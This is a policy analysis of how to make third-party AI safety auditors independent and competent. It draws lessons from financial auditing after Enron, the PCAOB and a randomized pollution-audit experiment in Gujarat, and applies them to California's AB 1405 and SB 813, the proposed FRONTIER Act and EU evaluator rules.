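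Some audit findings stay valid longer than others. The finding that Marlow required two approvals for the copies it made in 2030 will always be true. A finding about how managers make release decisions may hold for a year, but one about a model's safeguards can become outdated when an engineer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing management once or twice a year, examining releases and incidents as they happen, and using automated monitoring for settings that change from day to day. Auditors have not yet agreed how large a change must be to invalidate a finding.

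The FRONTIER Act would address part of this problem for very large developers. Once an IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to tell the government and the company. The Under Secretary can also order a new assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident or a major change to a model. But the IVO has to notice the change first. The bill gives it access to information on request but does not clearly require the developer to announce changes in advance. Companies that need only the annual compliance audit would have no equivalent updates.

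The public could also keep relying on a finding that the IVO had withdrawn. The bill requires developers to publish a redacted version of each regular assessment, but not of the supplemental report that corrects it. A short public notice would solve this, although it might alert thieves to a new weakness. Officials could reasonably delay the notice until the developer had fixed the weakness, as long as they set a deadline for the repair.

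## Auditor independence and the record of financial auditing

A skilled auditor with full access to a company can still report what the company wants to hear. An independent auditor has no strong reason to do so. Independence has five parts:

1. Who chooses the auditor? A company that is free to choose can look for a lenient one.
2. Who pays, and can the payment depend on the result?
3. What else does the auditor sell to the company? Consulting can bring in more money than the audit.
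4. Who can dismiss the auditor? A threat to hire someone else next year may be enough to soften a report.
5. Who checks the auditor's own work?

Financial auditors have faced questions about their independence for about a century, and one of their failures led Congress to rewrite the rules. The best experimental evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits in India.

### How a financial audit works

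A company's managers prepare its financial statements, which show what it earned, owns and owes. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the statements are fair.

The auditor first studies the company's internal controls, which are its routines for preventing errors and fraud. One common control is to have one employee order goods and another pay for them. If the controls work well, the auditor can test fewer transactions. Nobody can check every transaction at a large company, so the auditor compares a sample with outside evidence, for instance by asking banks to confirm balances or counting the stock in a warehouse.

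The auditor looks for material errors, meaning errors large enough to affect an investor's decisions. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold at about 5% of pre-tax profit. For a company with a pre-tax profit of $200 million, the auditor would plan tests to catch errors that add up to more than about $10 million.

At the end of the audit, the auditor signs an opinion. A clean opinion gives "reasonable assurance" that the financial statements are fair in all material respects, which is less than a guarantee. If the auditor finds serious problems, it can qualify the opinion, give an adverse one, or decline to give any.

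### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after using a network of partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had approved the accounts for years. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. These fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was a vital client for the Houston partners who ran the audit. In early 2001, Andersen took one of its accounting experts, Carl Bass, off its Enron work after Enron complained about his objections.

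Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as Enron came under investigation, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and all but closed.

Lizárraga, in *Integrity And Transparency In Financial Reporting*, describes the old arrangements as self-policing and rife with conflicts of interest. He worked in Congress when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, and later became a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. The Act changed most of the five parts of independence:

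- A committee of independent directors, instead of the executives, now chooses, oversees and can dismiss the auditor.
- An audit firm may not sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits.
- The partner who leads an audit must hand over to another after five years.
- A new non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), registers audit firms, inspects their work and can punish them.

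Chief executives and finance chiefs must also certify the accounts personally, and can go to prison for up to 20 years if they wilfully certify false ones.

The company still pays its auditor and can keep the same firm for decades as long as the partners rotate. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

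Research on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is more favourable about its benefits than early critics expected, but does not settle whether the benefits exceed the costs. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 papers and concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved, though it was hard to prove that the Act was the cause. The direct costs were substantial and fell hardest on small companies, but declined over time.

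The evidence about inspections is better. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States, which allowed Lamoreaux (2016) to compare auditors who were subject to inspection with those who were not. Auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls.

### What the inspectors found

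The PCAOB inspects every firm with more than 100 public-company clients each year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the recent rates for the six largest firms:

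| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary audits, because inspectors choose most audits based on risk. The PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. Even so, more than 20 years after Enron, inspectors faulted a quarter of the audits they examined at the four biggest firms. Other auditors did worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

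The Big Four's combined rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% by 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The later fall to 8% is harder to explain. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) casts doubt on the result, because the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. It puts the odds that chance alone explains the 2025 improvement at 1 in 14,000. The PCAOB published a staff study of the previous year's improvement but offered no explanation for this one.

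Audit firms see a draft of their inspection report and have 30 days to challenge it. The blog suggests that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but it labels this as speculation. Either better auditing or softer inspection could explain the sharp falls at BDO and Grant Thornton. Outsiders cannot check, because the law keeps the drafts and challenges secret. It also keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. An inspector of AI auditors could avoid some of this doubt by publishing how many draft findings it dropped, and why.

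Companies do use the results. In 2025 the PCAOB interviewed more than 250 chairs of audit committees, the board committees that hire auditors. Many compared their auditor's deficiency rates with those of peer firms, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*.

### The board's position in 2026

The PCAOB gets most of its money from a levy on public companies and brokers, so it does not depend on audit firms for funding. The SEC (2026) set the levy at $306 million for 2026. But the SEC also appoints the board's members and approves its budget, which means politicians can still undermine the board's independence.

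In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. In January 2026 the SEC cut the board's budget by 9.4% and replaced four of its five members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired Ernst & Young partner, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins expects new PCAOB members to bring board back* (2026). He knows how audits work, but he now oversees inspections of his former firm.

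The SEC has meanwhile set up its own group to investigate auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that enforcement may be moving there from the PCAOB. One argument for the change is that the PCAOB must keep its cases confidential until they end. The SEC's chief accountant said that audit firms "slow roll" cases for this reason, which can delay disclosure for years. The PCAOB still does enforcement work, however, and reorganised it into five specialised units in November 2026, according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026).

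### The Gujarat experiment

Sarbanes-Oxley changed many rules at once for nearly every public company, so researchers had few unaffected companies for comparison. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a cleaner test with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit since 1996.

Gujarat's system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could remove auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

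The researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
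- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers took measurements at some of the plants under the old rules. About 56% of these readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85% as legal, so 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59%. Auditors reported readings just under the limit for 73% of plants, where a reading would look legal without seeming suspiciously good.

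Under the new rules, the share of readings that falsely showed compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new rules. This strongly suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old ones, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The average effect also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. It fell to 0.11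 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, though they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

Plants had reason to fear an honest report. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them, and it reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. If the regulator had never acted on audits, making them more honest might have changed little.

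The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other to work. Rechecks alone, for example, give an auditor little incentive to be accurate if he needs a reputation for leniency to be rehired. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software that gives the plants, auditors and regulator no choice. J-PAL's figures on accuracy and pollution come from the experiment, so they do not show how well the statewide scheme works.

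### Independence clauses in AI laws

The two main American measures on AI auditors are California's AB 1405, which the governor signed in September 2026, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives. Neither adopts the central features of the Gujarat experiment.

| | US company accounts | Gujarat experiment | FRONTIER Act (bill) | AB 1405 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
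| Who chooses the auditor | Independent directors | Random assignment | The developer | The client |
| Who pays | The company | A central pool, at a fixed rate | The developer | The client, if the pay is reasonable |
| Other services | Most consulting barred | No special rule | No specific ban; regulations to cover conflicts of interest | No auditing of one's own work |
| Who can dismiss the auditor | Independent directors | Not the plant | No limit on the developer | No limit on the client |
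| Who checks the auditor | PCAOB inspectors | Engineers who remeasure 20% of readings | Under Secretary of Commerce, for independent verification organizations (IVOs) | A state agency, which can investigate complaints |

The FRONTIER Act would bar a developer and the auditor conducting its yearly compliance audit from having a financial interest in each other, and would bar payment that depends on the results. The developer could not pay a bonus for a clean report, but it could hire a different auditor the following year. The bill does not require independent directors to choose the auditor, so the executive in charge of safety could pick the person who judges that executive's work.

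IVOs, which would assess whether very large developers' precautions are adequate, face stricter rules. An IVO must prove its independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and the regulations must require it to disclose its funding and review its own staff for conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent IVOs are. Unlike the compliance auditor, an IVO must also send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot press for changes before officials see it.

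But an IVO would still get its income from the companies it assesses. Suppose Marlow AI, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, pays its IVO $6 million a year, and the IVO has two other clients that each pay the same amount. If Marlow switched to a rival, the IVO would lose a third of its income. Each of the Big Four accounting firms has more than 100 public-company clients, so losing one would hurt it far less. Andersen also had many clients, but its Houston partners still depended on Enron.

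AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state, and its rules apply to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq (2026), California does not yet require AI companies to have such audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has the text and earlier drafts. Auditors may not take on a client if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not evaluate systems they helped to build. The law treats licensed accountants as meeting these rules if they follow their profession's standards. That is reasonable for conflicts of interest, which those standards already cover. But the same clause also treats them as meeting the requirement for relevant expertise, and a licence in accountancy is weak evidence that a firm can judge the security of model weights.

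Gujarat's old safeguards were at least as strict on paper as California's, but they failed because plants still chose and paid their auditors. Germer (2026) similarly argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the FRONTIER Act is a meaningful step but still lacks truly independent verification.

A stronger system could build on the bill's existing provisions. The Under Secretary, who would license the IVOs, could also assign one to each developer for a fixed term of perhaps three years. Developers would pay into a common fund, as public companies do for the PCAOB, and the fund would pay the IVOs. The bill also lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Ordering these assessments at random and without warning would make them similar to Gujarat's rechecks.

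Under this plan, frequent auditor changes and rechecks could make it easier to steal a developer's weights, because each new auditor adds people who know how the weights are guarded. The Gujarat regulator did not face this risk. Long terms and small recheck teams would limit it. There may also be too few qualified IVOs at first for random assignment to make much difference. In that case, the Under Secretary could still choose the IVO and set the fee, so the developer could not shop for a lenient one.

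### Dependence on goodwill

Many outside assessors of AI models today depend on developers for access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues report that developers grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public seldom sees. Developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. An assessor that embarrasses a company may not be invited back, and even non-profits that charge nothing face this risk.

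Some assessors have more to lose than others. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers this tension concerning but thinks Redwood mostly avoids it, because losing official relationships with developers would be a setback but would not threaten its existence. An assessor can also work only from public information, but then it may know too little to be fair. Buck's example is AI Lab Watch, which rates AI companies. It rated Google poorly on security because Google disclosed little about its security, and some people at Google DeepMind considered the ratings less credible as a result.

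A legal right of access would let an auditor ask awkward questions without risking its access to the evidence. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors that right, but only while the developer retains them. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for auditors who accept weaker ones, and they call for an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. Several of them work at organisations that assess AI models, so they have first-hand experience of the arrangements they criticise.

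### Staff who move between developers and auditors

Many of the people who can assess a frontier model learned how while working at a frontier developer. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Miles Brundage, who leads the auditing institute AVERI, both used to work at OpenAI. If auditors were banned from hiring developers' former employees, they would lack much of the expertise they need.

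Auditors who used to work for a developer can still feel loyal to it and own its shares, but an auditor who hopes for a future job there is probably a greater risk. The developer can offer a much higher salary, and the auditor knows this while writing the report. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend a waiting period for moves in both directions.

AB 1405 requires a person who had material responsibility for a subject at a company to wait 12 months before auditing that subject there, but it sets no waiting period for auditors who want to join a company they have audited. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company they had audited for 12 months afterward, and in 2025 a California State Assembly committee proposed further limits on such moves. The final law forbids individual auditors to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

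The FRONTIER Act sets no waiting period, though the regulations on IVOs could add one. For compliance audits, its ban on financial interests covers the auditing organisation, but conflicts among individual staff need only be disclosed in the audit report, so a reviewer might own Marlow shares from a previous job. The bill is also unclear about an investment fund that owns part of both Marlow and its auditor. Financial regulators face a similar question because private equity firms are buying stakes in accounting firms. PCAOB member George Botic has asked for comments on what this means for independence, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

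Auditors can also become too close to a client without changing jobs. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial. California's governor has asked experts to consider placing IVO staff permanently inside frontier companies. Embedded staff would notice more than occasional visitors would, but the IVO should rotate them, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires for audit partners.

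### Where the comparison with accounting fails

Financial auditors measure in dollars and apply detailed standards that define revenue, debt and profit. Two competent auditors may disagree about the value of a building, but they agree on what they are measuring. AI safety has no common unit of risk, so even honest and fully independent auditors can disagree about whether the same precautions are adequate.

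This limits how far AI regulators can copy Gujarat's approach. The engineers could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method, and compare the result with a legal limit. A second auditor of an AI developer could recheck facts in this way, but not a judgement about whether precautions are adequate. If auditors earned bonuses for agreeing with a second opinion on such a judgement, they would have a reason to guess what the other auditor would say. Bonuses for accuracy should therefore apply only to factual findings. On matters of judgement, the regulator could commission a second opinion and publish any disagreement.

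Materiality does not carry over well to AI auditing either. A financial auditor can ignore small errors, because even several together will not change an investor's decision. But a single unapproved copy of a model's weights can be catastrophic, and an auditor who samples 60 records out of thousands will probably miss it. Sampling can show whether a control usually works, but an AI auditor also needs automatic checks on every copy.

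Bad accounts also tend to come to light eventually, when a company runs out of cash or has to correct its figures. Regulators can then trace the failure to the auditor. Catastrophes caused by AI should be very rare, so an auditor could approve weak safeguards for years without anything exposing the mistake.

PCAOB inspectors check whether an auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, which they can do even when nobody knows whether the opinion was right. An inspector could examine AI auditors in the same way. If an auditor reported that thieves could not reach Marlow's weights, the inspector would ask whether anyone had tried to break in, for how long, and with what help. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

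A California Chamber of Commerce representative opposed AB 1405, telling legislators that the law was premature and that a registry without clear standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. This is a good argument against treating registration as a mark of quality, but a weaker one against starting audits. Congress began requiring audited accounts from public companies in the 1930s, before the American accounting profession issued its first formal standards in 1939. Those early auditors did have an agreed unit of measurement, the dollar. AI auditors have no comparable measure, so they should begin with the claims they can check as facts.

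## Licensing and accrediting auditors

Regulators, investors and foreign governments that rely on an AI safety audit need some assurance that the auditor was competent, which independence alone does not guarantee. Several kinds of credential provide part of that assurance.

### What each credential assures

| Credential | Who grants it | What it assures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A government office | The auditor has identified itself, and officials can strike it off | California's AB 1405 |
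| Accreditation | A recognised accreditation body | The organisation can competently apply a particular standard | The UK Accreditation Service, for firms that certify AI management systems |
| Licence | Government | The organisation met official conditions before starting work | The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill |
| Certification of individuals | A professional body | A person has passed an exam or shown enough experience | The AI audit qualification of ISACA, an association of IT auditors |

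Licensing suits a non-proliferation regime best, because officials can reject an unfit organisation before it learns how a developer guards its weights. Registration does not ensure that an auditor has ever examined an AI model. Accreditation confirms that a firm can apply a particular standard, but that standard may have little to do with catastrophic risk. Certification can identify a skilled individual, but that person may work for a firm that the developer partly owns.

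People use "licensing" and "accreditation" loosely. California's process for independent verification organizations (IVOs) is closer to state accreditation, because auditors there will be able to work without IVO status, but the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes it as licensing.

### California's register and voluntary tier

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will require auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency before selling or carrying out an audit of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. The entry requirements are mostly paperwork, and the act does not require the agency to assess applicants' competence. According to the text published by CalMatters, auditors must list the laws they audit against and any accreditations they hold, describe their services in up to 500 words, and supply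 an operating procedure that refers to the standards they use.

The register has more effect once an auditor starts work. Each audit report must disclose any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, and the auditor must keep its supporting documents for 10 years. Anyone can report misconduct, including the auditor's own employees, whom the act protects from retaliation. The agency can strike an auditor off, but must first give it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Because this system relies on complaints, the agency may not remove a careless auditor until after secrets have leaked.

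SB 813, which the governor signed on the same day, creates the voluntary tier. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has recognised as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing assessment methods. Applicants must describe their qualifications, tests and metrics, and supply documents that let the agency verify their claims. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's status and consider conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity.

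The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, brought some of the deadlines forward. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs, eight months earlier than the law required, and until 1 December 2027 to open the register, 13 months earlier. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029, because a governor cannot change a date set by statute.

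Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. In the order, the governor asked for advice on whether the state should require independent verification of large developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The governor also raised the idea of a frontier-model "kill switch", which an IVO would test regularly. Either measure would give IVOs a compulsory role.

### Whether to license auditors before requiring audits

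The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators, lists earlier state bills with audit requirements, including a draft of SB 53. None of these requirements had become law. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may conduct audits, which standards auditors must apply and how to hold them accountable.

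An early version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI systems. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the necessary expertise in medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. The final law drops the commission and has the agency consult working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in more expertise but also gives developers a say in who is qualified to audit them.

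Illinois has taken the opposite approach, requiring audits from 2028 without a licensing system for auditors. Auditors must follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but few of these exist for catastrophic risk. Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of licensing AI auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027.

California's approach keeps unregistered auditors out but gives competent ones few customers. Illinois guarantees auditors customers, but it does little to keep sensitive information from incompetent ones. A better approach would be to set a date for compulsory audits and license auditors before then, so that firms have a reason to hire and train people. The FRONTIER Act would do roughly this for the largest developers.

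### External evaluators in the European Union

The EU does not license AI auditors. Developers that sign its Code of Practice agree to test their models for systemic risk and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, skill at testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. The developer decides whether an evaluator meets these criteria.

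The commitment has two large exceptions. A developer can skip external evaluation if its model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the Code's full risk assessment. It can also skip it if it looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and failed to find one. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call that stays open for 20 working days. A developer that finds no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

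Signing the Code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. The AI Act, which binds all developers of these models, requires them to evaluate their models but not to use outside evaluators. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf in individual cases, whether or not the developer has signed the Code.

### Applying for a federal licence

Suppose Congress enacts the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027, in the form now before the U.S. House of Representatives. Corran Verification, an imaginary company with 30 staff, most of them security engineers, wants to become an independent verification organization (IVO).

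1. By 28 August 2027, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must issue the licensing rules.
2. Corran submits a plan. This describes its tests and metrics, how it will prescribe corrections and check them, how it will keep its methods up to date, which subcontractors it will use, and what qualifies everyone involved. Corran has no biologists, so it names a university laboratory as a subcontractor.
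3. Corran discloses its funding and checks its staff for ties to the AI industry. It discovers that a frontier developer provides a third of the laboratory's income, and chooses another laboratory.
4. The Under Secretary asks a panel of experts on biological weapons for advice about the application.
5. The Under Secretary finds that Corran is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary also finds that every element of the plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models Corran assesses achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation.
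6. Corran receives its licence on 1 February 2028. It is the first IVO with room for a client, so existing very large developers must each hire an IVO by 1 February 2029.

The wording of the required finding is a problem because no IVO's plan can ensure that a model is safe. An IVO reports weaknesses and recommends corrections, but only the developer can make those corrections. An Under Secretary who read the bill literally could never issue a licence, and the duty to hire an IVO would never begin. Congress should instead require a finding that the plan is good enough for the IVO to detect serious weaknesses and recommend adequate corrections.

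The deadline could also cause trouble, because it starts running for every very large developer once a single IVO is licensed. If Corran could serve only two of five, the other three would depend on officials licensing more IVOs within a year. It would be safer to start the deadline when the licensed IVOs together have enough capacity to serve all of these developers.

The bill would license organisations rather than individual auditors. A senior member of the IVO must sign each report and certify that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest. Subcontractors take on the same duties as the IVO, which remains responsible for their work. The licensing provisions set no expiry date, so unless the regulations required renewal, Corran could keep its licence until officials found a reason to revoke it.

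### Revocation as an incentive

The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified do not have, or did not have, adequate safeguards against catastrophic risk.
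- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has broken its other duties under the bill.

Unlike California's law, the federal list does not mention cybersecurity lapses. An IVO that leaked its notes on a developer's defences could contribute more to proliferation than one that used outdated tests. The Under Secretary's regulations should make serious security failures a separate ground for revocation.

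The rule about models with inadequate safeguards has one exception. An IVO keeps its licence if it identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and the failure occurred only because the developer did not make them. This gives IVOs a reason to document the problems they find.

The rule is harsh in other cases, because it makes no exception for reasonable mistakes. Suppose Corran tests a model thoroughly and finds its safeguards adequate, and a year later a researcher discovers a new technique that could have defeated them all along. Corran did not identify the weakness, so on the bill's wording it would lose its licence. It would be fairer to ask whether Corran had enough evidence for its opinion, as inspectors of financial auditors do. An IVO that had barely examined the model would still fail that test.

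A strict rule may also produce very long reports. Suppose Corran has three clients that each pay it $6 million a year, including Marlow AI. Corran notices a minor weakness at Marlow, and has a 1% chance of losing its licence if it doesn't report it. The expected loss from staying silent is $180,000 a year (1% of $18 million), while reporting the weakness takes an hour. Corran will report it, along with hundreds of others, and officials may overlook the one that lets a thief reach the weights. The regulations could prevent this by requiring IVOs to rank weaknesses by severity, and by denying the exception to an IVO that buried a serious problem in a list of trivial ones.

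The rule is much less effective against pressure from a client. If Marlow threatens to leave unless Corran drops a serious finding, Corran can refuse and be left with $12 million a year, or give in and keep the full $18 million unless it loses its licence. In purely financial terms over one year, Corran does better by giving in if the chance of losing the licence is below one in three. The real chance is probably far lower, because nobody may ever exploit the weakness or discover that Corran knew about it.

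Apart from revocation, Corran would face little legal risk. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and only if they could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The bill sets fines for developers that break its rules on assessments but none for IVOs. The revocation rule could therefore make IVOs too cautious about small problems and too lenient about the large ones that clients most want to hide. Random rechecks like those in Gujarat would do more to correct this than a harsher penalty.

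Revocation is also hard to use when there are few IVOs, because each one that closes leaves several developers without an assessor. In 2005, American prosecutors charged the accounting firm KPMG with conspiracy over illegal tax shelters, but agreed to defer the prosecution if the firm paid $456 million and met other conditions, and later dropped the charge. Many observers thought the prosecutors avoided a trial partly because they feared reducing the four largest accounting firms to three. The Under Secretary would face the same problem with a market of three IVOs, so the regulations should include lesser penalties such as fines, supervision and a ban on new clients.

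### Private auditors, government reviewers or both

Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, wants licensed private organisations, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to compete for auditing work. Private firms are free to improve their methods, and they can pay more than government agencies, which helps them recruit people whom frontier developers also want. Officials would have to supervise only a few IVOs, each with detailed knowledge of its clients.

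Credit rating agencies show how official recognition of private evaluators can fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators gave official weight to the ratings of a few recognised private agencies, which made the ratings more valuable but no more accurate. Banks that created mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could choose the agency that offered the highest ones. A Senate investigation reported in 2011 that the agencies had later downgraded to junk more than 90% of the subprime mortgage securities they had rated AAA in 2006 and 2007. Limits on who chooses and pays an IVO are therefore as important as its licence.

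Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The American AI Security Act, which he introduced with Representative Mike Lawler on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before releasing or substantially modifying them. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release.

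The argument about clearances is strong, because some knowledge about weapons is secret and an assessor without access to it may not recognise a dangerous answer. The NSA also has no commercial reason to please a developer. But the agency itself breaks into foreign computers, so it might see a model's hacking skills as an opportunity as well as a danger. A review before release also comes too late to protect a model that the company has already used internally for months, and a month is too short to assess how the company is run.

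The bill would let a developer release its model if the government missed the deadline. This would stop officials from blocking a model through delay, but an understaffed agency would approve models by default. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the NSA extend the deadline when early tests revealed a specific danger.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer can show certain new models to the government up to 30 days before letting other trusted partners use them. According to MeriTalk, the order states that the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Officials can learn about a dangerous capability through the scheme only if the developer takes part, and the order gives them no power to stop a release.

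A combination of government testing and audits by licensed IVOs would probably work best. Government specialists could test for abilities that involve secret knowledge, including in models that companies use only internally. IVOs could examine weight security, records and management throughout the year. The FRONTIER Act would leave regular assessments to IVOs. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed compulsory evaluation by independent organisations, possible licensing of evaluators, and public or pooled funding to keep them financially independent, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A developer has an interest in how its evaluators work, but pooled funding would weaken its influence over them.

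### How much auditing capacity exists

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three other industry groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". The UK government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in Britain sold AI assurance, the general term for checking AI systems, and employed about 12,500 people. Of these firms, 84 specialised in AI assurance. Both descriptions can be accurate, because AI assurance includes work such as checking recruitment software for bias, which requires different skills from testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

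Few private organisations have tested frontier models in depth, and most of those specialise. SecureBio tests biology, Irregular tests hacking, Apollo Research studies deception by models, and METR measures how much work models can do alone. An IVO would need all these skills, and would also have to assess a company's security and management. The FRONTIER Act helps by allowing subcontractors, but several competing IVOs might rely on the same biologists. A mistake by that team could then affect every developer, and competition between the IVOs would not reveal it.

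The number of clients will limit the number of IVOs. If five very large developers each paid $6 million a year, the market would be worth $30 million. At $400,000 per specialist, including overheads, that would pay for 75 people, or 25 at each of three IVOs. By comparison, the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. Developers spending billions on AI could easily afford higher fees, which could support more IVOs, but the market is unlikely to resemble the market for auditing company accounts, which has thousands of clients.

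Government capacity also depends on money. An earlier draft by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, though Congress would still have had to fund this in its annual budget. The July bill lets the Under Secretary charge developers for the cost of registering them, but its licensing provisions include no similar fee for examining IVOs.

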